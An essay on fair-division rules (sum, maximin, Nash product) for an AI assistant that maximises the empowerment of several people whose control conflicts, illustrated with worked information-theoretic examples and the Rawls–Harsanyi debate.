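# Sum, Maximin or Nash Product: How an AI Assistant Should Combine the Empowerment of People Whose Control Conflicts

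## What is empowerment, and when does one person's gain cost another?

In research on artificial agents, empowerment measures how much an agent can influence what happens next. Researchers introduced it in 2005 as a general-purpose drive for robots and simulated organisms, and some now propose it as an objective for AI assistants. Such an assistant acts so that a person can bring about many different things, whatever they turn out to want, rather than guessing what they want and getting it for them. This objective is fairly easy to state for one person, but with several people the assistant also needs a rule for combining their empowerment scores, because more control for one can mean less for another. Three obvious candidates are adding the scores, raising the lowest score, and multiplying together each person's gain over some starting point.

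Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe an everyday conflict of this kind. An AI scheduling assistant keeps reserving the few good meeting rooms and time slots for a manager, which gives the manager more flexibility and leaves the rest of the team with less. This happens without malice, and the assistant may have no information about the others' plans. Now suppose the assistant works for the whole team, so that each member is a beneficiary, a person whose empowerment counts in the assistant's objective. Because there are no more rooms than before, the assistant still has to leave somebody with less choice, and it now needs grounds for deciding who and how much.

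### Measuring control in bits

How much choice does a colleague lose when the assistant books three of the four rooms she could have used? Counting the requests she can make won't tell. She may still be able to ask for any of the four, but if the booking system moves every request to the one room left, her requests all come to the same thing. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), saw this problem with counting actions: several actions can have one result, and one action can have several. They took their answer from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. A person's actions are the message sent, what happens afterwards is the message received, and empowerment is the capacity of the line between them:

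E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, or a sequence of actions over some number of steps, S′ is the state afterwards, and p(a) is a probability distribution over the available actions. The mutual information I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that someone who sees the outcome learns about the action. Its maximum over p(a) is the channel capacity, the most information the actions could carry. Because this is a maximum over all distributions, it depends on the person's situation and not on their habits.

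Mutual information equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, the uncertainty about something in bits. If every action has one fixed outcome, nothing remains uncertain once the action is known, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Empowerment in a deterministic world is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states an agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) note in their survey, *Empowerment*. The colleague with four free rooms has log2 4 = 2 bits, and the colleague whose every request ends in the same room has log2 1 = 0 bits.

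Empowerment in bits is easier to picture as a number of options. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes empowerment as the logarithm of the effective number of successor states that an agent can induce. Raising 2 to the power of the score therefore gives a person's effective number of options. A score of 2 bits corresponds to 4 options, 3 bits to 8, and 0 bits to a single option, which is no choice. In a 10-by-10 maze that Salge and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 in the best, or from 11 reachable cells to 46. Noise makes the count fractional. If a person has two buttons, and each produces its own outcome nine times in ten and the other button's outcome otherwise, their empowerment is about 0.53 bits, or roughly 1.4 effective options instead of 2.

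Anyone who measures empowerment has to choose where to measure the agent's effect. Klyubin and colleagues measure it at the agent's own sensors, so influence the agent never perceives doesn't count. Their example is a neuron that a surgeon can see you firing but that you will never notice. Jung and colleagues instead use the next state of the world, which is more convenient for an assistant that serves several people because everyone's influence is measured in the same place. A voter who tips an election but never hears the result, for example, has influence only by the second measure. The world-state score is never lower than the sensor score because, as *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* by Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv points out, information has to enter the environment before it can reach anyone's senses.

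Empowerment also depends on the time horizon. Salge and colleagues note that over a single step, an agent shut in a small cell can score as high as one in an open field, provided the walls are a step away. Over a very long horizon, every place becomes reachable from every other, so all positions score the same. A meeting-room assistant that looks one hour ahead and one that looks a quarter ahead could disagree about who has lost empowerment.

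### Two other scores

Effective empowerment is the mutual information I(A; S′) under the policy a person actually follows, rather than the maximum over all policies. Yang and colleagues estimate it in their work on bystanders by sampling many runs of a simulation. It can never exceed empowerment, and it can fall far below. A colleague who may take any of four rooms but always takes the same one has 2 bits of empowerment and 0 bits of effective empowerment, because her choice is entirely predictable. If she picks at random between two favourites, she has 1 bit of effective empowerment.

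This makes effective empowerment a slightly odd measure of freedom. Yang and colleagues illustrate it with two agents in locked rooms, one of whom has a key. They give the key-holder the higher score even if it never chooses to leave. That score fits the capacity better than their own formula, because a key the agent never uses under its policy adds nothing to the mutual information.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, have a different complaint. Channel capacity, they argue, has no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals, and reaching goals is a large part of what people mean by power. So they start from goals. A goal is any set of states in which a person would count it as attained, and the assistant considers a wide range of possible goals without forming a view on which one the person has. For each goal g, C(g) is the discounted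 chance of reaching it. C(g) is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected value of C(g) at the next step, times a discount factor a little below 1, so that distant success counts for less. The expectation uses a model of how this person would behave if they had that goal, mistakes included. Goal-attainment power is then

Iₕ = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over all possible goals g

with h for the human in question. (The letter is the same as for mutual information, the quantity isn't.) A person who can attain any one of k goals for sure scores log2 k, so for reliable choices the scale agrees with empowerment.

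The exponent ζ expresses a preference for reliability. It must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If a person has two buttons, each with its own certain prize, empowerment is 1 bit and goal-attainment power, leaving delay aside, is log2(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Suppose instead that each button gives one of two prizes of its own with equal probability, so that there are four prizes in all. Empowerment is still 1 bit, because one can always tell from the prize which button the person pressed. But the person can now get any particular prize only half the time, so with ζ = 2 goal-attainment power falls to log2(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits. With ζ = 1 it would have stayed at 1 bit.

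The other big difference is that goal-attainment power accounts for human error. Heitzig and Potham work out the best size of menu for a person who chooses imperfectly. If the person is 20 times as likely to pick the right item as any particular wrong one, and ζ = 2, goal-attainment power peaks at about 19 items and then declines. Empowerment, which ignores mistakes, keeps rising with every item the assistant adds. To calculate goal-attainment power, the assistant needs a model of human behaviour and a list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model would lead to wishful thinking about how much power people have.

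### Why not just work out what people want?

The main alternative is for the assistant to infer people's goals. In an assistance game, a standard model of this approach, the assistant starts out uncertain about a person's utility function and learns about it by interacting with them. Heitzig and Potham object that this requires a true utility function to exist and be identifiable. People's goals change, different goals can explain the same behaviour, and predictions about them stay uncertain. The difficulty grows with the number of people affected. Yang and colleagues point out that an assistant often doesn't know the objectives of the people around its user, which can vary widely.

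A score based on control avoids much of this. The assistant can tell that four free rooms on Thursday leave a colleague more options than one, without knowing why she wants a room.

Empowerment also ignores what a person actually wants. Salge and colleagues point out that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek the outcome somebody desires if that outcome isn't a state of high empowerment. Suppose a colleague needs a video link for a meeting, and the one room available to her is the only one that has it. An assistant that takes that room away and offers her three others raises her empowerment from 0 bits to 1.58, but leaves her without the link she needs. Goal-attainment power has the same problem as long as all possible goals have equal weight. Heitzig and Potham present it as a working hypothesis that an assistant can be useful while knowing nothing about people's actual goals,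 and they suggest a middle course in which it gradually learns to give likelier goals more weight. Treating this as a hypothesis seems right, because there are good reasons not to rely on inferred goals, but whether an assistant can do without them entirely is still an open question.

### The feasible set and rivalry

In the four-room example, now two colleagues, Ana and Ben, depend on the same assistant. It offers some of the rooms to Ana and others to Ben, and each of them picks one. If Ana gets one room and Ben gets three, Ana scores 0 bits and Ben scores 1.58. If each gets two, both score 1. If Ana gets three and Ben gets one, the scores are 1.58 and 0. The assistant could also leave one room out, offering two to Ana and one to Ben, which gives 1 and 0. The feasible set contains every combination of individual scores that some policy of the assistant can bring about.

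Some of these combinations are wasteful. When Ana's score is 1 and Ben's is 0, the assistant can raise Ben's to 1 by offering him the idle room, and Ana loses nothing. The combinations that allow no such improvement form the edge of the feasible set. Rivalry means that, on that edge, one person's score can rise only if another's falls.

One person's loss doesn't prove rivalry. An assistant that counts only the manager's empowerment has no reason to release a room the manager can't use, so the team can lose the room even though the manager gains nothing. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, assistants reduced a bystander's control even when they could have taken actions that helped both people. A better policy for the assistant can prevent that kind of harm without anyone having to choose between people. Rivalry is the conflict that remains under such a policy, and it has at least three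 sources.

Scarce resources are the most familiar source of conflict. Heitzig and Potham consider an assistant that splits a fixed amount between two people, where holding an amount m gives a person f(m) bits of power. If f is a straight line, as they think plausible for money that a person can spend on hiring others to act for them, then one person loses exactly one bit for every bit the other gains. With rooms, however, a person who goes from one room to two gains a full bit, while a person who goes from three to two loses only 0.58 bits. How much power one person loses for each bit the other gains therefore depends on how many rooms each of them already has.

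Physical obstruction closes off routes. Salge and colleagues describe a grid world from the early empowerment experiments in which a box that the agent can't push lowers the empowerment score of the cells around it, because it blocks the way. If the agent can push the box and see where it ends up, the box raises those scores, because the agent now has something to move. An object can thus be an option for one person and an obstacle for another, as when only one of two colleagues can move a heavy partition in an office corridor. The assistant's own body can also be an obstacle. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one of the simulated assistants occupied the square that the bystander was trying to reach. Unlike scarcity, obstruction may not involve a fixed total to share out. Sometimes another route, or another place for the assistant to park, will serve everybody, and obstruction produces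 rivalry only when there is no such alternative.

Noise is the least intuitive source of conflict. Ana and Ben share a staircase lamp with two switches, hers at the bottom and his at the top, and flipping either switch changes the lamp. If Ben leaves his switch alone, Ana decides whether the lamp is on, and she has 1 bit of empowerment. If Ben flips his at random half the time and Ana can't see him do it, the lamp is as likely to be on as off whatever she does, and her empowerment is 0. If he flips it at random one time in ten, she has 0.53 bits, the same as with the unreliable buttons. Ben hasn't taken anything from her or blocked her path, but his flips add noise to her control of the lamp.

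Capdepuy and colleagues study exactly this situation with a model from telecommunications, the multiple-access channel, in which several senders share one receiver. The actions of two agents "collide" in the next state of the environment, which becomes a choke point for the information from both. What the two can achieve together is a capacity region, the set of rate pairs (R_A, R_B) that satisfy three limits:

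R_A ≤ I(A; S′|B)

R_B ≤ I(B; S′|A)

R_A + R_B ≤ I(A, B; S′)

The top two lines limit what each agent could send if the other's action were known, and the bottom line limits the total. For the staircase, all three limits are 1 bit, so Ana can have the whole bit, Ben can have it, or they can share it. Capdepuy and colleagues find that in general only one agent can send at its maximum rate, and that this restricts the other, although some channels don't have this conflict. The capacity region is closely related to the feasible set, but it describes one fixed environment in which the two agents vary their behaviour, whereas an assistant can also change the environment, for instance by wiring in a second lamp.

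An assistant can also remedy noise more easily, by sharing information. Two people who act at the same moment can't know each other's choice unless something they both have access to reveals it. If the assistant tells Ana what Ben is about to do, she can allow for it and recover her full bit. But Capdepuy and colleagues prove that while common knowledge can raise the amount of information an individual agent sends, it can't raise the total of new information, meaning information that wasn't already in the common source.

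Scoring people one at a time can also overstate how much control they have together. In the staircase example, suppose the assistant's model predicts that Ana and Ben will both leave their switches alone. Each then has an empowerment of 1 bit, because each could control the lamp if they chose to. The scores add up to 2 bits, but a lamp that is either on or off can carry at most 1 bit. The total is too high because each person's empowerment is computed on the assumption that everyone else acts as predicted.

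Salge and colleagues, summarising work by Capdepuy, describe a range of outcomes when agents share an environment and each maximises its own empowerment. At one extreme, as in a zero-sum game, one agent can gain empowerment only if another loses it. At the other, empowerment stays high overall even though every agent acts selfishly. In some cases, the agents' strategies settle into intricate equilibria that resemble Nash equilibria, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In one of the simulations, agents benefit from having others nearby because all they can sense is how many others are in each direction. An agent on its own has nothing to sense, and an agent in a dense crowd can't move, so the agents do best in structures that keep them close together with room to move. Salge and colleagues had no formal classification of these cases, and the definition of empowerment doesn't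 determine in advance which kind an office, a household or a hospital ward will be.

### The three rules

Where rivalry exists, the assistant needs a rule for picking a point on the edge. Eᵢ(π) denotes beneficiary i's score when the assistant follows policy π. The score can be empowerment, effective empowerment or goal-attainment power, but it must be the same measure for everyone.

- Sum rule: choose π to maximise Σᵢ Eᵢ(π). The assistant looks for the largest total, whoever holds it.
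- Maximin rule: choose π to maximise minᵢ Eᵢ(π). The assistant makes the lowest individual score as high as it can.
- Nash product rule: choose π to maximise Πᵢ (Eᵢ(π) − dᵢ), with no Eᵢ(π) below dᵢ. The assistant looks for the largest product of individual gains, each counted from that person's baseline dᵢ.

Maximin often leaves ties because many policies can share the same lowest score. Leximin, the usual refinement, breaks these ties by choosing the policy with the highest second-lowest score, then the highest third-lowest, and so on. The baseline in the Nash product is the disagreement point from bargaining theory, the position people fall back on if they reach no agreement. For an assistant, it could be zero or the score each person would have without any help.

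## How does each rule divide the same control?

Ana and Ben now share a building with 12 switches, and the assistant assigns each switch to one of them. Every switch has two positions and controls a separate appliance, such as a lamp or a fan. The switches don't interfere with each other, so each person's total is the sum of the bits from their switches. Ana's controls are reliable, so each switch she gets is worth 1 bit. Ben works his switches through an input device that fails half the time. When it fails, a warning light comes on and nothing else happens.

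Information theorists call this a binary erasure channel. Half the time an observer sees the position Ben chose and learns 1 bit, and the other half the observer sees only the warning light and learns nothing about his choice. Each switch therefore gives Ben 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 bits. If the device instead set the switch at random in the failed cases, without any warning, Ben's choice would come out wrong a quarter of the time. Each switch would then give him only about 0.19 bits, because nobody could tell when it was wrong.

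### Twelve switches

If Ana gets n switches, she scores n bits and Ben scores 0.5 × (12 − n). With both baselines at zero, the main possibilities are:

| Switches (Ana / Ben) | Ana's bits | Ben's bits | Total | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 / 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 / 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 / 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 0 / 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

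If Ana gets n of the 12 switches, the two scores add up to 6 + 0.5n. This total rises with n, so the sum rule gives her all 12. The product of the scores is 0.5 × n × (12 − n), which peaks at n = 6, so the Nash product rule gives each person 6 switches. Maximin makes the scores equal, which happens when n = 0.5 × (12 − n), so Ana gets 4 switches and Ben gets 8.

Compared with the sum rule, the Nash product costs 3 bits of the total and maximin costs 4. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, measure this kind of loss as a share of the largest possible total, so the price here is 25% for the product and 33% for maximin. They prove that for two people who could each reach the same maximum, the product never costs more than 6.7%, given standard assumptions about the feasible set. Ana could reach 12 bits and Ben only 6, so that limit doesn't protect the total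 here. The limit rises as people's maximum scores grow further apart. (Their own version of maximin compares the fraction of their personal maximum that people reach. By that standard the fairest split would be 6 and 6, where Ana has half of her 12 bits and Ben has half of his 6.)

The three rules also respond differently to how bad Ben's device is. If it failed only one time in a hundred, each of his switches would be worth 0.99 bits. The sum rule would still give Ana all 12 switches, even though an even split would reduce the total by just 0.06 bits. The Nash product splits the switches 6 and 6 however unreliable the device is, because multiplying all of Ben's scores by the same number doesn't change which product is largest.

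Under maximin, Ben gets more switches the less he can do with each one. If his device failed nine times in ten, each switch would give him 0.1 bits. Giving Ana 1 switch and Ben 11 would produce scores of 1 and 1.1, while giving Ana 2 and Ben 10 would produce 2 and 1. The lowest score would be 1 either way. Leximin would break the tie by choosing the second split, but even that would total only 3 bits out of a possible 12.

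Maximin doesn't always reduce the total this much. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) cites earlier work that, under fairly restrictive assumptions, constructed maximin allocations whose totals come close to the best possible sum in large problems. That seems plausible when people differ in which items suit them, because the assistant can then give each person items they can use well. But Ana gets more than Ben out of every switch, so the assistant can't match switches to people in this way.

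### Twelve doors

Now the assistant has 12 doors, and it opens each one for either Ana or Ben. Every door leads somewhere different, and each person chooses one of their doors and always gets through it, so a person with n doors has log2 n bits of empowerment. With 6 doors each, both score 2.58 bits, for a total of 5.17. If Ana gets 8 and Ben 4, they score 3 and 2, for a total of 5. If Ana gets all 12, she scores 3.58 and Ben, who can only stay where he is, scores 0. The even split has the largest total, the largest product and the highest minimum score, so all three rules give each person 6 doors.

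This is because each extra switch doubles the number of settings a person can bring about, so it always adds one bit. An extra door adds only one option, so, as with the meeting rooms, each door adds fewer bits than the last, and the twelfth adds only 0.13. An assistant that maximises the total number of bits therefore gives the next door to whoever has fewer doors.

This comparison changes two things at once, though, by removing both the switches and Ben's disadvantage. Suppose Ben's doors have locks that visibly jam half the time, which leaves him with 0.5 × log2 n bits. The sum rule then gives Ana 8 doors and Ben 4, for scores of 3 and 1. The Nash product still gives them 6 each, with scores of 2.58 and 1.29, and maximin gives Ana 3 and Ben 9, with 1.58 bits each. So under the sum rule, Ben's disadvantage still reduces his share when returns are concave, but by less. He gets a third fewer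 doors than in an even split, whereas before he got no switches. If we instead keep the switches and repair Ben's device, every split totals 12 bits, so the sum rule ranks them all equally.

Control measured in bits can also grow faster than the resource. For example, an assistant might divide 12 different books between two people, who can each arrange their own books on a shelf in any order. One person with all 12 can produce 12! orders (12 × 11 × ... × 1), or 28.8 bits. Two people with 6 books each have 9.5 bits apiece, or 19.0 together. The sum rule gives all the books to one person, even though both are equally good at arranging them and the rule doesn't determine who should get them. The Nash product and maximin both give each person 6 books, which reduces the total number of bits by 34%.

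The sum rule doesn't always divide control unequally. It concentrates control when bits grow faster than the resource, or in proportion to it if one person gets more from each unit. Heitzig and Potham expect their own formula, which favours the less empowered, to keep an even split between equally able people even when each further unit adds slightly more than the last (mildly convex returns).

### Slopes on the edge of the feasible set

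The difference between the rules is easier to see on a graph with Ana's score on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical. For the switches with Ben's faulty device, the edge of the feasible set is a straight line from (12, 0) to (0, 6). The line has a slope of −1/2, so Ana loses 2 bits for each bit Ben gains.

The sum rule weighs all bits equally, so moving along the edge towards Ben raises the total only where Ana loses less than one bit for each bit he gains. That never happens with the switches. With the doors, the edge bulges outwards, so Ana's loss for each bit Ben gains rises as doors move to him. When Ana has 8 doors and Ben has 4, moving one door to Ben takes 0.19 bits from her and gives him 0.32, so the total rises. When they have 6 each, moving another would take 0.26 bits from her and give him only 0.22.

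The Nash product weighs proportional changes, in each case relative to what the person has gained over their baseline. With 8 switches for Ana and 4 for Ben, moving one switch to him costs Ana 1 of her 8 bits, or 12.5%, and adds 0.5 to his 2 bits, or 25%. With 6 each, the percentages are both 16.7%, and with 4 for Ana and 8 for Ben they have reversed. On a smooth edge, the best point for the Nash product is where

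bits Ana loses per bit Ben gains = (Eₐ − dₐ) / (E_b − d_b)

with a for Ana and b for Ben. At 6 and 6 switches the right-hand side is 6/3 = 2, which is the exchange rate.

Under maximin, the exchange rate makes no difference. As long as Ben's score is lower, the assistant raises it if it can, however much Ana loses. On the graph, the assistant moves along the edge to the diagonal, where the scores are equal, or as close to it as the edge allows.

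In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) treat the three rules as averages from one family. The sum corresponds to the ordinary mean, the product to the geometric mean, and maximin to the extreme case where only the lowest value counts.

### What each rule means for someone who is harder to empower

Should Ben get fewer switches because his device wastes half of them, more to make up for it, or the same number as Ana? Philosophers and economists have argued about very similar cases for decades. They wrote about utility, or goods such as income and rights, so their arguments don't apply directly to bits of empowerment, and some hold up better than others when adapted.

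Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes a disabled person in a position close to Ben's, who gets half as much utility as somebody else from any given income. Dividing a fixed income to maximise total utility gives the disabled person less money, and they also benefit less from it. Sen assumes that further income brings less and less utility, so his case resembles the jamming doors more than the switches. He accepts that the sum rule produces equality among people who are all alike, but he calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity". The 12 doors with no jamming locks are an example, since they are split evenly only because everyone has the same diminishing returns, and the split becomes uneven once one person's locks start to jam.

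Sen adds that a person with a low total doesn't necessarily gain less from the next unit. If an extra unit would do more for the disadvantaged person, the sum rule favours them. In the switch example, an extra switch never does more for Ben. An assistant following the sum rule would also have no reason to repair Ben's device, because the total is 12 bits whether or not he can use a switch properly.

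The best defence of adding scores comes from Harsanyi (1975). *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* argues that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in the society would choose the arrangement with the highest average utility. For a fixed number of people, this is also the arrangement with the highest total. Someone equally likely to be Ana or Ben can expect 6 bits under the sum rule, 4.5 under the Nash product and 4 under maximin.

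But Harsanyi averages utility, and a bit isn't a unit of utility. Most people would probably choose 5 switches for certain over a coin toss between 12 and none, since the first few switches matter more than the last few. If doubling a person's bits were always worth the same amount to them, their utility would be the logarithm of their bits. Maximising average utility would then mean maximising the sum of those logarithms, which is the same as maximising the Nash product with a baseline of zero. Harsanyi's argument supports adding up bits only if each further bit is worth as much to a person as the one before, and I see little reason to expect that.

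His objections to maximin carry over more easily. In one of his examples, a doctor has enough antibiotic for one of two patients with pneumonia. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Under maximin, the doctor gives the drug to the patient with cancer, who is worse off, although the other would benefit far more. The assistant does something similar when it gives Ben 10 switches so that he has a single bit.

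Rawls, whose theory of justice Harsanyi was attacking, made the best-known case for putting the worst-off first. Harsanyi argues in part that maximin is a terrible way to make risky choices, since anyone who always guarded against the worst outcome would never cross a street. A year before that critique appeared, Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, had written that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different from maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty, and set out to defend the standard without relying on the rule. Harsanyi reports that Rawls also appeals to Kant's principle that people should treat each other as ends and never merely as means. On this view, giving Ana every switch because she is more productive with them makes Ben a means to a larger total. Harsanyi answers that denying someone a resource they had no prior right to isn't using them,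 and that putting one person's trivial need ahead of another's urgent one would be at least as bad by Kant's standard. His first answer has some force here, because neither Ana nor Ben owned the switches. It would have less if the assistant were taking away switches Ben already relied on.

Rawls's difference principle concerns primary goods, things that any rational person would want, rather than utility or bits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* lists income, wealth, powers and prerogatives among the inequalities that it covers. If we treat the switches themselves as the good to be shared, the principle gives Ana and Ben 6 each, regardless of the faulty device. Sen thinks this is too hard on disabled people, because what matters is what a person can do with a good. His objection is a reason to compare bits instead of switches, and comparing bits leads maximin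 to give Ben 8. But Sen doesn't endorse maximin either. He objects that leximin doesn't account for how much people stand to gain or lose. It ranks scores of 3 and 2 above scores of 10 and 1 just as firmly as it ranks them above 4 and 1. It also doesn't account for how many people lose, which matters a great deal when several people are in Ana's position.

The usual defence of the Nash product is proportional fairness, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) traces to telecommunications, where engineers wanted a compromise between efficiency and fairness. A division is proportionally fair if no alternative's percentage gains add up to more than its percentage losses. If Ana and Ben have 6 switches each, moving to the sum rule's division would raise Ana's score by 100% and lower Ben's by 100%. Moving to maximin's division would lower hers by 33% and raise his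 by 33%. Neither can complain that the other's advantage causes them a proportionally larger loss.

This defence doesn't always work. With the books, going from 6 each to all 12 for Ana would raise her score by 204% and lower Ben's by 100%, so the even split isn't proportionally fair even though it has the largest product. No other split is either. *Price of Fairness for Allocating a Bounded Resource* (2015) notes that a proportionally fair solution may not exist. The guarantee holds when the feasible set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, but the set of scores Ana and Ben can get from dividing the books isn't convex.

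Even where the defence works, Ben gets as many switches as Ana but half as many bits, and he would still get 6 switches if his device were far worse. Under the Nash product, the faulty device doesn't reduce his share of the switches, but he gets no extra ones to make up for it, so Sen's complaint about dividing primary goods applies here too.

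## Which rules stop one person being sacrificed for many?

With two beneficiaries, only one person stands to gain from the other's loss. An assistant that serves a whole firm faces a harder problem, because small gains to many people can add up to more than everything one person has. There are three protections that such a person might want:

- Nobody falls to zero, as long as some policy leaves everyone with some control.
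- Nobody falls almost to zero. This takes a fixed floor, such as 1 bit, that doesn't sink as more people join.
- No number of small gains to others can justify a large loss to one person.

### A hundred colleagues against one

Suppose an assistant runs the calendars, rooms and equipment of a firm with 101 staff, each of whom has 10 bits of empowerment, or 1,024 effective options. The assistant finds a policy that would raise 100 of them to 10.1 bits, or about 1,098 options, but reduce the control of the remaining person, Clara. How much control could Clara lose under each rule before the assistant would reject the policy?

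The sum rule provides none of the three protections. The hundred colleagues gain 10 bits in total, so the policy raises the sum whenever Clara loses less than 10 bits. She has only 10 bits, and if she loses them all, the sum stays the same. With one more colleague gaining, the sum would rise even if Clara lost everything.

Under the Nash product with baselines of zero, raising each of 100 colleagues' scores by 1% multiplies the product by 1.01^100, or about 2.7, so the policy is an improvement unless it divides Clara's score by more than that. The rule permits her score to fall to about 3.7 bits, which leaves her with 13 options. It never permits a fall to zero, because the whole product would then be zero. But with 1,000 colleagues the factor is about 21,000, and the rule permits a fall to 0.0005 bits, or 1.0003 effective options, which is one for any practical purpose. Every 231 extra colleagues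 divide her lowest permitted score by ten.

Maximin rules out the policy if Clara loses anything, because the lowest score starts at 10 bits and her loss would bring it below that. This holds whether a hundred people would gain or a million.

These figures assume that the assistant must either adopt the whole policy or reject it. If it can adopt the policy to any degree, Clara does much better under the product. Suppose each of N colleagues gains 0.01 bits for every bit she gives up. If Clara keeps s bits, the product is s × (10.1 − 0.01s)^N, which for 100 or more colleagues is largest at s = 1,010/(N + 1). With 100 colleagues she keeps all 10 bits, with 1,000 she keeps about 1, and with 10,000 about 0.1. The amount she keeps still shrinks as the group grows, but in inverse proportion to the number of people instead of exponentially.

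Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general guarantee of this kind for a learning agent that serves n people with different reward functions. The policy with the largest product gives each person at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, and no larger fraction can be guaranteed in every case. *Online Nash Welfare Maximization Without Predictions* (2022) describes a similar guarantee for divisible items, in which each of N people gets at least 1/N of the value of having everything. Both results require that the agent can divide items or mix policies, so they don't cover the all-or-nothing choice. The guarantees are also weak in large groups. In a group of 1,001, a person who would have 10 bits under maximin is guaranteed only about 0.01 bits.

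In small groups, the product does far better than its worst case. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) tested it on 1,281 real cases from Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods such as inherited furniture. The test compared what each person received with their maximin share, which is the most they could secure by sorting the goods into one pile per person and taking the worst pile. The product gave everybody their full share in more than 95% of the cases and never gave anyone less than three-quarters of it. But groups on Spliddit average about three people, and the fraction of the maximin share that the product guarantees in theory drops from a half for three people to about a tenth for 101.

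### The same test in reverse

Now suppose Clara starts with 1 bit and her hundred colleagues still have 10 bits each. A new policy would raise Clara to 1.01 bits and cut everyone else to 1.01 as well. An assistant following maximin adopts it because the lowest score rises, even though the colleagues lose 899 bits in total and Clara gains only 0.01. An assistant maximizing the product would also let the colleagues lose more than Clara gains, but for her 1% gain it would accept a loss of at most 0.001 bits per colleague, or 0.1 bits in total.

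This is essentially Harsanyi's objection. Besides the doctor with too little antibiotic, he imagines a large society in which one person has a severe intellectual disability. A new treatment would improve this person's condition very slightly, but society could pay for it only by denying some of its most brilliant members all higher education. Maximin requires the treatment, however many people lose their education and however much they wanted it.

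Rawls had cautioned against arguing from counterexamples, because they may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as presumably every theory is. What matters, on his view, is how often and how far it goes wrong. Harsanyi replies that this excuses mistakes of detail, but his cases are aimed at the basic principle. He grants that the two theories would recommend much the same thing in most everyday situations. That is less reassuring for an AI assistant, because one that searches many policies for the highest minimum will take an extra hundredth of a bit wherever it can find one, however much control other people lose.

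A second reply limits where maximin applies. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) presents his principles as meant for the basic structure of society. In his 1974 article, as Harsanyi quotes it, he adds that maximin isn't meant for questions such as how a doctor should treat patients, because it is "a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi calls this a "singularly inept defense". Harsanyi says his examples don't depend on scale, since one can also ask whether a whole country should give its scarce medical staff to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asks how many people must be involved before the basic principles of morality change.

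Harsanyi is right that the number of people affected can't justify restricting maximin to the basic structure of society, but a basic structure differs from a doctor's surgery in more than size. People grow up under a constitution or a system of property and can rarely opt out of it, and it shapes nearly everything else they can do. Those differences make the restriction defensible. But a scheduling assistant that allocates meeting rooms is much closer to the doctor than to the constitution, so on Rawls's own account maximin wasn't made for it. The case for maximin would be stronger if one assistant controlled the payments, transport and door locks of an entire city.

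Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that people often mistake this dispute for a technical one about decision theory, when Rawls's model expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, and Harsanyi's expresses an ideal of impersonality. If that is right, no calculation about Clara and her colleagues will settle the dispute, though calculations can still show what people lose under each ideal. Harsanyi himself accepts maximin as an approximation for problems like setting income tax rates, where it needs fewer detailed comparisons between people.

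### Putting a floor under everyone

A third way to answer Harsanyi is to keep the priority only for people who are badly off. Suppose the assistant maximises the total but may not push anyone below 3 bits. In the original case, Clara could fall from 10 bits to 3 but no further, however many colleagues gain. This limit protects her from falling almost to zero, which the product doesn't do.

A floor doesn't stop many small gains from outweighing one person's large loss above it, and it leaves open what the assistant owes people who are already below it. Many people can also be sacrificed for one. Suppose Clara has 1 bit and can't get beyond 1.01. If people below the floor have absolute priority over people above it, the assistant will cut a hundred colleagues from 10 bits to 3 to give her another hundredth of a bit. If the assistant instead tries to bring as many people as possible up to the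 floor, it has no reason to help Clara, because she can't reach it. Somebody also has to choose the floor, and the assistant would treat a person at 2.99 bits very differently from a person at 3.01.

Spliddit used a rule of this type until 2016. When stricter standards of fairness could not be met, its algorithm guaranteed everyone their maximin share and then maximised the total. One user tried the demo with three people and five equally valuable items, and it gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. Each person's maximin share was one item, and every split that met this guarantee had the same total, so the rule did not favour a more even one. Caragiannis and colleagues note that maximising the product instead gives two people two items each and the third person one. Spliddit switched to the product in May 2016.

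### Why small gains are hard to rule out

Maximin doesn't allow Clara to be sacrificed for any number of colleagues, but in the reverse case it requires sacrificing any number of colleagues for her. Could a rule prevent the first sacrifice without requiring the second?

Taken literally, the ban on letting small gains justify a large loss is too strong, because it stops a consistent rule from preferring some outcomes that are better for everyone. Suppose 101 people have 10 bits each. Clara loses 5 bits and the other hundred people gain 0.1 each. Then the same thing happens a hundred more times, with a different person losing each time. Everyone loses 5 bits once and gains 0.1 bits a hundred times, so they all end up with 15 bits. But a consistent rule that counts none of the steps as an improvement can't rank the final result above the starting point.

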